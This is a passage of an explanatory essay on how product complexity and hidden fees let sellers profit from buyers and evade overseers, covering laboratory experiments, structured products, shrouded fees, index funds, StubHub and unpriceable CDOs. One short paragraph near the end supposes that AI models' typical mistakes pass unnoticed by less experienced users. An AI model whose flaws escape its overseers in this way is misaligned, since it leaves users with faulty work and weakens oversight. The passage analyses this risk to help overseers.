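| Average price paid, two sellers | 205.7 | 348.4 |
| Average price paid, four sellers | 126.0 | 164.5 |
| Buyer mistakes, two sellers | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| Buyer mistakes, four sellers | 14.6% | 27.8% |

Complexity raised the price paid by 69% with two sellers and by 31% with four. The benefit of having more sellers is well established here, but the difference between those percentages is less certain, because Beckett's tests could not rule out that complexity had the same effect in both kinds of market. Buyers made about twice as many mistakes with four sellers, where they had more numbers to compare and three wrong offers instead of one. They still paid much less, because the sellers they picked by mistake also charged less.

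More rivals brought more confusion, as expected from Carlin's model, but sellers profited from it much less. With sixteen sub-prices, sellers kept about 35% of the gains from trade when there were two of them and about 9% when there were four. Competition would therefore seem harmful to an overseer who counted only mistakes and helpful to one who looked only at prices.

The two-seller markets repeated the first experiment almost exactly, but their average prices were 46 tokens higher with one price and 77 tokens higher with sixteen. Groups of students at the same college evidently differ a good deal, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size.

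### Weaker results from other laboratories

Earlier experiments provide weaker evidence. In Kalaycı and Potters (2011), *Buyer confusion and market prices*, two sellers chose how many attributes to give a product. Extra attributes made the product harder to evaluate but no more valuable. When there were more attributes, buyers made worse choices and prices were higher. Prices were also higher than in markets with computer buyers that made no mistakes. Jin and colleagues object that the human buyers were under strong time pressure and knew nothing about the sellers' incentives, so they had little chance to be suspicious.

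Kalaycı's later *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* let sellers split a price into at most three parts. According to Beckett, buyers again made more mistakes with complex prices. The link between high prices and complexity was unclear with human buyers, possibly because three parts are too few to hide much. Kalaycı's sellers also chose how complex to make their prices, so the complex markets may have differed from the simple ones in other ways, whereas Beckett imposed the maximum complexity on sellers. In a third experiment by Kalaycı, from 2016, markets with more sellers had lower prices, but buyers made no more mistakes in them.

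Jin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sitzia and Zizzo (2011) in which the products were lotteries of varying complexity. Sellers did not charge more for the complex ones, though buyers seemed to buy more of them. Overall, the evidence that complexity causes mistakes is stronger than the evidence that sellers reliably exploit those mistakes by charging higher prices.

### Students and sums

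Beckett's participants were about 20 years old on average and scored higher on numeracy tests than the groups researchers had used to develop those tests. Jin and colleagues admitted nobody over 25. Ordinary households would probably make more mistakes with the same arithmetic, but they would also have more at stake, since a receiver who was off by one lost about five cents. A person choosing a mortgage can also take a week, use a calculator or ask someone else.

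A calculator would have removed the difficulty in both experiments. Adding sixteen numbers is tedious, but everyone knows how to do it and can recognise the right answer. A saver looking at Jayanne 4, by contrast, would not have known which calculation to do. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about work that takes expertise to understand, or about prose and code, where a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

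The players also had no reputation to lose, since the software kept reshuffling them among anonymous partners, and no regulator could fine them. That probably made exploitation more common than it would be among firms that want customers to return. However, buyers and receivers had an easier task than they would outside the laboratory, because no product or secret number required a complicated description. They could have treated all complexity as a bad sign without ever rejecting something good.

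## Do banks earn more on investments that are harder to understand?

A saver who rejects every complicated investment may miss a feature they want, such as protection against a crash. Jayanne 4 was a *retail structured product*, an investment that banks sell to households and that pays out according to a preset formula based on an index or share. Célérier and Vallée studied 53,541 of these products, which more than 400 distributors offered in 16 European countries from 2002 to 2010. Savers put an estimated €1.45 trillion into them.

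### Turning a formula into a number

Célérier and Vallée used a commercial database that describes every payoff in English, in the same way across countries and years, because brochures differ in language, length and style and are hard to compare. A program searched each description for the wording of particular *features*, which are clauses that change what the saver receives. Examples are a cap on gains and the averaging of half-yearly readings in Jayanne 4. The program also counted the characters in each description and the number of *scenarios*, which it found by looking for words such as "if" and "otherwise."

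Célérier and Vallée illustrate the method with two products tied to the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies.

| | Unigarant | Fixeo |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Volksbanken Raiffeisenbanken, Germany, 2002 | Crédit Agricole, France, 2010 |
| Term | 5.5 years | 3 years, or 1.5 if it ended early |
| Features | 1 | 3 |
| Scenarios | 1 | 4 |
| Characters | 226 | 636 |
| Could the saver lose everything? | No | Yes |

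Unigarant returned the saver's money plus half of any rise in the index. If the index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, Fixeo ended and paid 112% of the saver's money. Otherwise it ran for three years and paid 124% if the index had recovered to its starting level. If the index was still down, savers got their money back as long as the fall was no more than 40%, and bore the whole fall if it was larger. Fixeo's three features are the early ending, the fixed payment and the exposure to a large fall. A saver who put in €1,000 would get all of it back if the index ended 40% down, but only €590 if it ended 41% down.

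These counts are crude because they treat every feature as equally hard to understand, and the scenario count leaves out averaging. They also can't separate the features a saver needed from the ones the bank added for its own benefit. But the three measures agree reasonably well, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7.

The average product had 2.5 features. Célérier and Vallée adjusted for changes in the mix of countries, distributors, terms and underlying assets, and found that complexity rose by more than 15% between 2002 and 2010. The financial crisis barely interrupted the rise. Banks seem to have added features to existing designs while withdrawing simpler products.

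### What the saver sees and what the bank keeps

Savers probably notice the *headline rate* more than any other number. It is the yearly return that a product pays in its best case. Fixeo's was 8%, and Commerzbank put the rate in the name of one product, "6.2% Reverse Exchangeable Total." The headline rate averaged 8.2% across the 26,352 products for which Célérier and Vallée could measure it, while the benchmark five-year interest rate averaged 3.7% over the same period.

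The saver can't see the *markup*, which is the gap between what the buyer pays and the product's estimated fair value. Fair value here means what it would cost the bank to buy investments that cover the promise it has made. Célérier and Vallée estimated it by simulating the index with the equation

dS/S = r dt + σ(t, S) dW

where S is the index level, r is the interest rate, dW is a random shock and σ is the size of the shocks. They took σ from the prices of traded options and let it vary with the date and the level of the index. Many products depend on rare, large falls, which a model with a constant σ would price badly. Applying the payoff formula to each simulated path, converting the result into today's money and averaging over the paths gives the fair value. If a product sells for €100 and the average is €96, the markup is €4.

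This takes a lot of work for each product, so Célérier and Vallée priced only 141 of the 53,541, all tied to the Euro Stoxx 50. They chose 102 from July 2009 and 39 from October 2010. The average markup was 0.76% a year, or 3.8% over five years. Disclosed fees brought the five-year total to about 7%.

The next table shows how headline rates, markups and later returns differed between more and less complex products, in percentage points a year. The comparisons control for other differences between products, such as the year and country of sale.

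| | One more feature | One more scenario | 100 more characters | Products compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | +0.29 | +0.11 | no clear link | 26,352 |
| Markup | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.13 | 141 |
| Return at maturity | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.26 | 5,282 |

So a saver who chose a product with one more feature typically saw a higher advertised return, paid a higher markup and ended up with less. An extra 0.34 points is about 45% of the average markup, but the sample is small and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.6 points. The markup comparisons are between products from the same distributor, so they don't just reflect expensive banks selling more complicated products.

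Disclosed fees had no significant relationship with complexity. The extra profit on complex products was in the part of the price that savers could not see, and some distributors advertised products with "zero fees." Célérier and Vallée suggest that a 2007 European directive requiring distributors to disclose their fees may have given banks more reason to move their profit into the formula.

The return figures come from matured products that paid everything at the end. These earned 2% a year on average, 1.7 points less than a riskless investment over the same period. The period includes the 2008 crash, so it was a bad one for products tied to shares, and the database recorded the final payoff for fewer than half of the matured products. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the results table in the 2016 paper gives 0.40 points of lost return per feature, while the text gives 0.58.

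Estimated markups depend on the model too. They came out negative for 27 products, mostly because people who buy bonds and deposits are also lending money to the bank that issues them. When Célérier and Vallée accounted for the banks' own borrowing costs, only two remained negative. Products on which investors could lose everything had markups 0.78 points a year higher than the others, but Célérier and Vallée advise caution about this figure because it depends on pricing rare crashes correctly.

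All of these results are correlations. Nobody assigned features to products at random, the way Beckett assigned sub-prices, so a bank that expected its customers not to shop around might have chosen both a complex formula and a high markup. July 2009 was also an unusual month for pricing anything that depends on a crash.

The abstract of the journal version, Célérier and Vallée (2017), *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, again links complexity to higher headline rates, greater risk and higher bank profits. Unlike the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is the source of all the coefficients above, it doesn't mention later returns or which banks sold the complex products. It also describes the banks' motives differently. In 2016 the evidence was described as consistent with banks "strategically using product complexity," but in 2017 complexity was described as "a by-product" of catering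 to savers who want high returns.

If complexity is a by-product, a bank may only want to advertise a high return, and the formula is long because it includes the conditions that let the bank afford that return. The bank still profits from savers' difficulty in following the formula if they would have refused the product after understanding those conditions. But it would presumably switch to a simpler product if it could advertise the same return.

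### Catering or sharing risk?

The more favourable theory is that complexity helps people share risk, because structured products package options that households would find difficult to trade directly. A cautious saver can give up some gains for a guarantee, and a bolder one can accept the risk of a crash for a higher coupon. People who take more risk expect more in return, which would explain why complex products had higher headline rates and were more likely to expose savers to a total loss.

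Célérier and Vallée's preferred explanation draws on a theory of attention by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which people give too much weight to whatever stands out and compare numbers by their ratio. A headline rate four points above the interest rate is twice as high as the interest rate when that rate is 4%, but three times as high when it is 2%. Banks would therefore gain most from high headline rates when interest rates are low.

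Célérier and Vallée could test this prediction because the 16 countries had seven different interest rates between them. When the benchmark rate was one point lower, the gap between headline rates and the benchmark was 0.64 points wider, so headline rates fell only about a third as much as the benchmark. Products were also more complex and more likely to put all the saver's capital at risk when rates were lower. Célérier and Vallée argue that only catering explains the wider gap and the greater complexity.

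That seems too strong, because low interest rates also make guarantees expensive. To be sure of returning €100 in five years, a bank must set aside about €82 if the interest rate is 4% and about €91 if it is 2%, so the money left to buy a share of the index's gains falls from about €18 to €9. To offer the same best case, the bank has to add a cap, use averaging or put the saver's capital at risk, and a well-informed saver might agree to that. Guarantees have also become more common again since interest rates rose. *Structured products surge as Esma flags cost gaps and scenario blind spots*, an article in the trade outlet Structured Retail Products, reports that the EU's markets regulator attributes the recent growth of these products to interest rates and capital protection.

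Célérier and Vallée's evidence about customers is weaker still. Savings banks, which they describe as serving mainly rural and low- to middle-income households, sold products with 0.24 more features than commercial banks did. Private banks, whose clients are wealthy, sold products with 0.20 more. If complexity served to match people's tastes for risk, savings bank customers would need to have the most elaborate tastes, but their products had only slightly more features than those sold to private banks' wealthy clients. The comparison also doesn't account for differences between countries, and it uses the type of bank as a stand-in for buyers' incomes.

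In France, the pattern now seems to run the other way. The country's markets and insurance regulators surveyed firms along the whole sales chain for AMF-ACPR's *Distribution, frais et performance des produits structurés* (2026). They found that bank networks selling life insurance to the general public mostly offer standard structured products. Unusual ones more often go through outside advisers, whose clients tend to be wealthier and better informed. But of 50 structured notes with a defined target market, 14 were aimed at a market that included investors with the least knowledge and experience, and some of those 14 were very risky or hard to understand.

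The markup is better evidence for catering. If competing banks were only tailoring products to savers' needs, an extra feature would raise the price by roughly what it cost to supply. The fair value already includes the cost of covering the feature, so the markup would stay about the same. A bank might still earn a higher markup on a new design until rivals copied it, but that does not obviously explain why the whole difference appears in the undisclosed part of the price.

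### Could an informed saver want these products?

A high price alone doesn't prove exploitation, since a product may be worth more to some buyers than a pricing model estimates. Vokata (2022), who studies financial products that almost certainly do not benefit their buyers, raises this objection to earlier research on both expensive and complex structured products. Researchers can't observe what each investor wanted, so they can't easily rule out that the product met those wants.

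One reply is to find products so expensive that hardly any informed person would want them. *The dark side of financial innovation* (Henderson and Pearson, 2011) valued 64 issues of SPARQS, an American product that Henderson and Pearson's working paper (2009) describes as the most popular listed structured equity product. They found that buyers paid almost 8% more than fair value on average, and estimated that the average expected return was slightly below zero. A saver who wanted safety could have expected more from an ordinary deposit, and Henderson and Pearson found no tax or liquidity advantage that might make up the difference.

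This makes the risk-sharing defence of SPARQS hard to sustain. But Henderson and Pearson studied one family of products, so their 8% figure is little evidence of whether a simpler design would have been cheaper. They claim only that their findings are consistent with sellers using complexity to exploit uninformed investors.

*Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) handles the problem of unknown preferences more neatly. Egan found cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds on sale at the same time, so taste for risk can't explain why anyone bought the expensive one. The bonds were one-year reverse convertibles issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012, according to a summary by the research firm Alpha Architect (2020). A reverse convertible contains the same kind of clause that exposed Fixeo's buyers to a large fall.

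In an earlier version of the study, *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, Egan (2014) found that investors bought more of the expensive bonds than of the cheap ones, and that brokers earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling the expensive ones. In the published version, the broker's fee was typically twice as high on the worse bond.

Since the two versions of a bond were equally complex, complexity can't explain why people bought one rather than the other. The broker's fee is a better explanation. Complexity may still have made people depend on a broker, since a buyer who could value a reverse convertible would have noticed the better offer. Egan's comparison can't show whether it did, because it doesn't include simple bonds sold by the same brokers. It does suggest that some of the apparent reward for complexity could be a reward for controlling the advice that confused buyers rely on.

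### Savers who would otherwise have stayed out

The best evidence for structured products comes partly from the same researchers. In *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?*, Calvet, Célérier, Vallée and a colleague (2020) studied Sweden, where banks introduced products with a capital guarantee between 2002 and 2007. Households adopted the products quickly, and adoption was associated with an increase in the expected return on their financial portfolios, especially for households that had previously shown little appetite for risk.

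Shares pay more than deposits on average, so people who avoid them altogether give up a good deal of money over a lifetime. Calvet and colleagues modelled how households save over their lives to work out why a guarantee would change their minds about investing. In the model, the guarantee had a large effect on households that were pessimistic about the stock market, and on those that both felt losses more strongly than gains and judged each investment separately from the rest of their wealth. The Centre for Economic Policy Research version of *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* also reports welfare gains.

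A bank can therefore charge a substantial markup and still leave a household better off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deposit pays 2% a year, an index fund is expected to earn 6% and a guaranteed product is expected to earn 3% after the bank's markup. On €10,000, someone who moves from the fund to the product can expect to earn €300 a year less, while someone who moves from the deposit and would never have bought the fund can expect to earn €100 more. Both pay the same markup, so measuring markups alone doesn't show who is better off.

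These Swedish gains are in expected returns, which depend on the assumed return on shares, while Célérier and Vallée measured what savers actually received. The products also differ. The Swedish evidence supports the capital guarantee, which Unigarant provided with a single feature and a 226-character description. It is much less clear that a cautious household would need Fixeo's three features, one of which put the household's capital at risk.

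Célérier compared the two studies in the Institut Louis Bachelier's *Interview Claire Célérier* (2024) and called the Swedish findings "more nuanced." Célérier thought financial innovation could serve households or extract money from them, depending on how banks use it. On this evidence, the part of a structured product that raises the bank's profit is often complex, even though the useful part may be quite simple.

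### The market since 2021

Structured products have become more popular since these studies. In France, retail sales grew from about €23 billion in 2021 to almost €42 billion in 2023, according to AMF-ACPR's *Cartographie des produits structurés* (2025). Across the EU, about €392 billion was outstanding at the end of 2024, according to Structured Retail Products.

In their 2026 report, the French regulators compared 65 representative structured products, worth €5 billion, with index funds that tracked the same underlying assets from 2022 to 2024. The structured products trailed the funds by 2.4 points. But share prices rose over those years, and the funds would have offered no protection if prices had fallen. In a flat or slightly falling market, a structured product could have done better because it can pay its coupon even when the index gains nothing. Structured products also offered less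 protection than many buyers might assume. Only 14% of the 4,046 products still running at the end of 2024 guaranteed the whole capital at maturity whatever the underlying asset did.

Some products follow an index with a *decrement*, which counts dividends as reinvested and then subtracts a preset amount. AMF-ACPR describes this feature as hard to understand, but in the regulators' figures for 6,472 products that ended between 2022 and 2024, those with a decrement performed about as well on average as those without. The regulators think this may be because rising markets ended most products early. They expect the decrement to hurt savers when markets are flat or falling, so these results may understate its cost.

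In a sample of 60 products, entry costs averaged 5.83% of the sum invested and ranged from 1.20% to 13.16%. These are the firms' own figures, and the report doesn't compare them with the complexity of each product, so they can't confirm the link that Célérier and Vallée found. But the formula does make costs hard to judge. The saver pays the whole cost at the start and gets none of it back if the product ends early. An entry cost of 5.83% is about 2.9% a year over two years but 0.6% a year over ten. Products that ended early from 2022 to 2024 lasted two years on average, although their formulas allowed for eight to twelve.

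The formula sets the saver's payout regardless of how much the issuer and the sellers earn, so a saver can be paid in full without noticing the cost. AMF-ACPR points out that the saver bears this cost through worse terms, because paying the sellers less would leave room for a higher return or better protection.

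## Why do hidden fees survive competition?

A bank that put the full cost of a structured product on the first page of its brochure ought to win savers from banks that hide the cost in a formula. It would only have to explain what the other banks were charging. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) quotes the economist Shapiro, who made this argument in 1995 about equipment and its spare parts. A manufacturer could lower the price of the parts, tell buyers the cost of the whole package, and take customers from its rivals.

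Printer makers seem to have passed up this opportunity. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Yet someone who prints ten pages a day at ten cents each will spend $1,460 on printing over four years, possibly with a printer that cost $50. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. The company could have moved this information at almost no expense, which makes the cost of printing a *shrouded fee*, a charge that the seller could show plainly but leaves hard to notice.

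### The honest hotel

Gabaix and Laibson use an example about hotels to explain why no rival exposes such fees. The numbers here are adapted from it. A room costs the hotel 100 to provide. Guests can also buy an extra, such as parking, which costs the hotel nothing and sells for 20. Half the guests are unwary. They don't think about parking when they book, and they pay for it when they arrive. The other half are wary. They expect a high charge and avoid it by taking a taxi, which costs them 5 in money and trouble.

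The hotel earns 20 from half its guests, or 10 per guest on average, so competition pushes the room price down to 90. An unwary guest pays 110, while a wary guest pays 90 and spends 5 on avoiding the extra, for a total of 95.

Suppose an honest rival charges 100 with parking included, and advertises what the first hotel charges for parking. Every guest reads the advertisement and becomes wary. Guests who used to pay 110 can now pay 100 at the honest hotel, or 95 at the first hotel if they take a taxi. They stay at the first hotel and take the taxi, so the honest hotel gains nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Customers who learn about the fee become less profitable for every firm, including the one that taught them.

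To find when this happens, write c for the cost of the room, p for the price of the extra, s for the share of guests who are unwary and e for the effort of avoiding the extra. Competition sets the room price at c − s × p, so a wary guest pays c − s × p + e in all. This is less than the honest price c whenever

s × p > e

In the example, s × p is 10 and e is 5, so the fee stays hidden. It would stay hidden as long as more than a quarter of guests were unwary.

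| Share of guests who are unwary | Room price | Unwary guest pays | Wary guest pays, with effort | Effort spent per guest, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82 | 102 | 87 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 90 | 110 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 94 | 114 | 99 | 3.5 |
| 20% (open prices) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If only 20% of guests overlook the parking charge, a hotel that hides it would have to ask 96 for the room. Wary guests would pay 101 in total, including the 5 they spend to avoid the charge, so they would choose the honest hotel. Hotels then advertise parking at 5, the most they can charge before guests start avoiding it.

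A campaign that teaches too few guests about the parking charge makes the rest worse off. As the unwary share falls from 90% to 30%, the discount on the room shrinks while the parking charge stays at 20, so each remaining unwary guest pays 12 more. More guests also waste effort avoiding parking that costs the hotel nothing to provide. Everyone pays 100 only when the unwary share drops below a quarter. For a range of shares above that threshold, the model also has an equilibrium with open prices, so a market that starts with open prices may keep them.

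Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument relies on buyers assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Wary guests do this, and they are right. But they respond by avoiding the parking, and they still book the hotel because the room is cheap. The hotel loses 10 on each of them and would turn them away if it could, but it cannot tell them from unwary guests when they book.

Hotels also earn the same profit whether they hide the fee or show it, because competition returns the fee income to guests through lower room prices. A regulator who looked for unusual profits would find none. In Carlin's model, by contrast, buyers' confusion raises firms' profits.

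The model helps the first hotel a good deal by assuming that firms choose their prices and advertising at the same moment, so the hotel can't react to the advertisement. In practice, if the advertisement made its guests wary, the first hotel would lose money at 90 and would have to raise its room price. The honest hotel might then win some guests, but at 100 it would only break even on them, so it would still have little reason to pay for the advertising.

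### Fees that customers meet repeatedly

Hidden fees are much harder to sustain when customers learn to avoid them. Guests in the example face the fee once. Suppose instead that a bank account has a fee that comes up three times, and that unwary customers avoid it after paying it once. The bank collects 20 from each of them, while a wary customer has to spend 5 of effort each time, or 15 in total. An honest bank then wins the wary customers unless s × 20 is more than 15, where s is the share of customers who start out unwary. The fee therefore stays hidden only if s is over 75%.

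Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held a bank account. They still expect shrouding to last, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. Consumer magazines could help customers learn faster, but they may be short of money or have interests of their own. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managed portfolios, which give readers a reason to keep buying the magazine.

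### A rule that let one kind of fund hide its charge

India's financial regulator accidentally created a good test of whether investors overlook fees. *The Impact of Shrouded Fees* (Anagol and Kim, 2010) studies two kinds of Indian mutual fund. Open-end funds accept new money at any time, while closed-end funds accept it only at launch. The two kinds were fairly similar, because most of the closed-end funds let investors withdraw at least monthly and all were due to become open-end later.

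Open-end and closed-end funds could both pay for marketing and sales through either an entry charge, which the fund deducted at once, or a start-up charge, which it could deduct gradually. In April 2006 the regulator restricted open-end funds to entry charges and closed-end funds to start-up charges, saying that this would make fees more transparent. In January 2008 it abolished start-up charges for new funds.

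| Period | Funds that could deduct the charge gradually | Closed-end funds launched |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2006 | Both kinds | 2 in 66 months |
| April 2006 to January 2008 | Closed-end only | 45 in 22 months |
| After January 2008 | Neither | 0 in 20 months |

The 45 new closed-end funds raised $7.6 billion. Most of them charged about 6%, compared with an average of 1.75% for open-end funds. On an investment of 10,000 rupees, an open-end fund would take 175 rupees on the first day, while a closed-end fund would take 600 rupees over three years. That is about half a rupee a day, which an investor could hardly distinguish from ordinary movements in share prices. Advertisements for closed-end funds typically mentioned that there was no entry charge.

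The limit on both charges was 6%, so after January 2008 a closed-end fund could still have asked for the same amount openly, but none tried. This suggests that fund companies expected investors to refuse a 6% charge they could see. Anagol and Kim also considered whether investors preferred to pay later, but an investor would have to discount the future at more than 100% a year to prefer paying 6% over three years to paying the most common entry charge, 2.25%, immediately. Investors didn't get better management for their money either. After adjusting for risk, closed-end funds earned about 0.8 percentage points a month less than open-end funds, even before these charges.

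Share prices fell sharply in 2008, which might have stopped new launches anyway. But open-end equity funds still took in about $100 million a month in 2009, while closed-end equity funds took in nothing.

Brokers may be part of the explanation, since they brought in about 72% of the money flowing into Indian funds and were said to depend on these charges for their income. A 6% charge would have given them a strong reason to recommend closed-end funds. But they would have had the same reason after January 2008, so the charge probably had to be hard for investors to notice as well as lucrative for brokers. India later banned distribution fees. Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017), in *On the impact of regulating commissions*, found no evidence that the ban reduced the flow of money into funds, and thought that fund companies had most likely kept paying brokers from other revenue.

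Anagol and Kim estimate that investors paid about $500 million more than they would have in open-end funds. That estimate looks too high, because the difference of 4.25 percentage points on $7.6 billion comes to about $320 million, and even the full 6% would be only $456 million.

The study shows that the expensive funds grew for almost two years despite cheaper rivals with visible fees. It doesn't confirm the rest of the hotel story, because wary investors avoided the start-up charge by choosing open-end funds, and the closed-end funds offered them no discount.

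### The same 500 shares at very different prices

An S&P 500 index fund holds the shares in an index of large American companies and tries to match the index's return. Every such fund does the same job, so there is little reason for one to need a longer explanation than another. Unnecessary complexity is therefore easier to identify in these funds than in structured products, where an extra clause may be useful.

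*Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares 38 of these funds between 1994 and 2017. It illustrates the range of prices with two funds that earned 31.46% and 31.47% before expenses in 2019. On a $10,000 investment held for one year, Schwab's fund charged $2, while the most expensive version of Deutsche's charged $506. Much of the $506 was a one-off sales charge, which would matter less to someone who held the fund for longer. Schwab described its fund's goal in 14 words, while Deutsche used 60, partly to explain that any dividend income was "incidental to the pursuit of its objective."

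DeHaan and colleagues measured how complex each fund's writing was by counting words and sentence lengths, how many other funds shared the same document, and how much of the summary repeated the details. They measured the complexity of its fee structure by how many versions of the fund were on sale and how many kinds and tiers of charges it had. Funds whose expense summaries were one standard deviation more complex, a typical difference between funds, charged annual fees that were 0.28 to 0.45 percentage points higher. Funds whose fee structures were more complex by the same measure charged 0.35 to 0.52 points more.

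The link between complex fee structures and higher fees partly results from how the two were measured. A sales charge counts as complexity and also adds to the fund's cost. DeHaan and colleagues also used the most expensive version of each fund as its price, and a fund with five versions is more likely to include an expensive one. The wording of the prospectuses provides cleaner evidence. Those for expensive funds used more words to state the same objective and to describe the same risk that share prices may fall. But the risk comparison covers only 25 funds, and across whole prospectuses neither total length nor sentence length was clearly linked to fees.

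This evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that wordy prospectuses caused investors to overpay. DeHaan and colleagues treat high fees and complexity as two parts of one strategy, as in Carlin's model. They add that managers may never have chosen the strategy consciously, because firms can arrive at profitable habits by experimenting and copying each other, a selection process that requires no intent to deceive.

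Competition had some effect, since the cheapest funds were also larger. Even so, in 2017 investors in the more expensive funds paid 0.64% of their money in fees, compared with 0.14% in the cheapest fifth of funds. The difference came to $358 million in a single year for a product anyone could have bought for less. Gabaix and Laibson suggest why companies that sell expensive funds don't explain this to their customers. A customer who understands how much fees matter will buy a cheap index fund, which earns the seller little profit.

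### Fees that appear at the checkout

StubHub, an American website where people resell event tickets, was for a while in the position of the honest hotel. From January 2014 it showed the full price of each ticket upfront. In August 2015 it ran an experiment on several million users, which *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses. Half the users continued to see full prices, while the other half saw StubHub's fee, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout.

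Users who saw the fee late spent 21% more over the ten days of the experiment, and 14% more of them bought at least one ticket. They were 19% more likely to select a ticket. Many changed their minds when the fee appeared, and at that step they were 45% less likely to complete the purchase. But enough extra people had reached that step to more than offset those who left. Buyers in this group also chose more expensive tickets, often for rows closer to the stage, and this accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue.

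Experience protected buyers only a little, since showing fees late still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times. Buyers who had seen the fee late were also slightly less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year, so the practice doesn't seem to have driven customers away. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late.

An earlier StubHub experiment with 99 soccer matches found a similar effect on purchases, though with less certainty. But the result may not hold for every online shop. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. When the cinema revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at the checkout, more people began a purchase, but more also dropped out, and it sold about the same number of tickets.

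Buyers can't avoid StubHub's fee the way hotel guests can avoid a parking fee by taking a taxi, so wary buyers can't get a discount at the expense of others. Revealing the fee late paid off for another reason, which Gabaix and Laibson mention as an extension of their model. People who overlook a cost may buy something they would otherwise have done without, so a seller who discloses the cost may lose those customers without any rival gaining them.

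### Adding up the fees for the buyer

StubHub showed buyers a single fee late in the purchase, but many financial products split their fees into several charges. Carpenter, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2021), in *Choice Architecture to Improve Financial Decision Making*, tested whether buyers do better when someone else adds up the charges. The experiment took place in a laboratory, with real prepaid cards as the payment, although Beckett calls it a natural field experiment. Each of the 129 participants chose one of three cards, which came with deposits, five separate fees and different terms for insurance against a $10 loss.

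After fees, two of the cards paid the same amounts, but one was worse because its insurance left a 15% chance of the loss, compared with 10% on the other. When the fees were in the fine print, about 20% of participants chose the worse card. A table that listed the same fees side by side reduced that share by 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Carpenter and colleagues subtracted the fees from the deposits, the share was 18 points lower than with the fine print, and people also took about a third less time to decide.

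This suggests that people mainly had trouble combining the fees, since those who saw all of them clearly in a table did little better at avoiding the worst card. Beckett reports that White and colleagues repeated the finding for several kinds of product in 2023. But adding up the fees didn't clearly lead more people to the card that suited them best. That card had no insurance, so choosing it required a judgement about risk, which a total of the fees couldn't settle.

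### Who would tell the overseer?

An overseer who relies on rivals to point out flaws should ask what those rivals would gain. A rival has a reason to reveal a flaw if customers who learn about it would switch to the rival, but not if they can easily work around it and keep the benefits of the flawed product. Gabaix and Laibson propose estimating this balance in each market as a ratio. In the simple version of their model, the ratio is the share of unwary customers times the hidden price, divided by the effort of avoiding it, and markets with a higher ratio should have more hidden fees. None of the four field and laboratory studies measured this ratio, so the evidence that buyers overlook fees is much stronger than the evidence for this particular reason why rivals stay silent.

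Well-informed users are also unlikely to warn others. A wary guest pays 95 for a stay that would cost 100 under honest pricing, and would lose that advantage if everyone else became wary too. If an overseer asked only wary guests about the hotel, they would truthfully say it was good value for them.

The same could happen with AI models, although these studies did not test it. Programmers who know a model's typical mistakes can check for them and still save a good deal of time, while less experienced users accept the code with its mistakes. If a competing company published a guide to those mistakes, readers might use it to get more out of the model they already had.

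## Can an overseer who has all the facts still be fooled?

Hotel guests overlook the parking charge, and Jin and colleagues' receivers trusted sums they had rushed. More care or time would have prevented both mistakes. But some flaws can go undetected however careful the overseer is, because finding them would take more computing power than anyone has.

Multiplication is a simple example. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but someone who sees only the product has to search for the factors. For a well-chosen number with 1,000 digits, no known method could finish the search on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) uses this to design a contract that no buyer could price. The contract contains such a number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded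 to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller chose the factors and so knows which digits win, but a buyer who has read the whole contract can't work them out and so can't tell what the contract is worth.

Nobody sells such a contract. Arora, two other computer scientists and the economist Markus Brunnermeier (whose definition of understanding came up earlier) wanted to know whether the same thing could happen with products that banks do sell.

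### Pooling loans

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pays out from a pool of loans, such as mortgages. Arora and colleagues' 2011 article gives the example of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million unless the borrower defaults, which happens 10% of the time. The pool pays $90 million on average. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest, called the junior tranche. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than 0.1%.

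Pooling also protects a buyer who knows less than the bank. Suppose the bank knows that the default rate is really 15%. The pool is then worth $5 million less on average, but the junior tranche absorbs nearly all the loss, so the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less. A bank that keeps a large junior tranche also shows that it trusts its mortgages. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved that, under certain assumptions, a single CDO is the best way for a seller to deal with buyers' suspicion.

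DeMarzo's proof is about a seller with one pool, but a large bank may sell hundreds of CDOs, and it decides which loans go into each one.

### The booby trap

In Arora and colleagues' model, the bank's loans fall into classes, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. In a good class, each loan has a 50% chance of default, a high rate that keeps the mathematics simple. In a bad class, or "lemon", every loan defaults. The bank knows which classes are lemons. Buyers don't, but they know the default rates for both kinds of class and roughly how many lemons to expect. Each pool contains D loans, each from a different class, and everyone can see which classes went into which pools.

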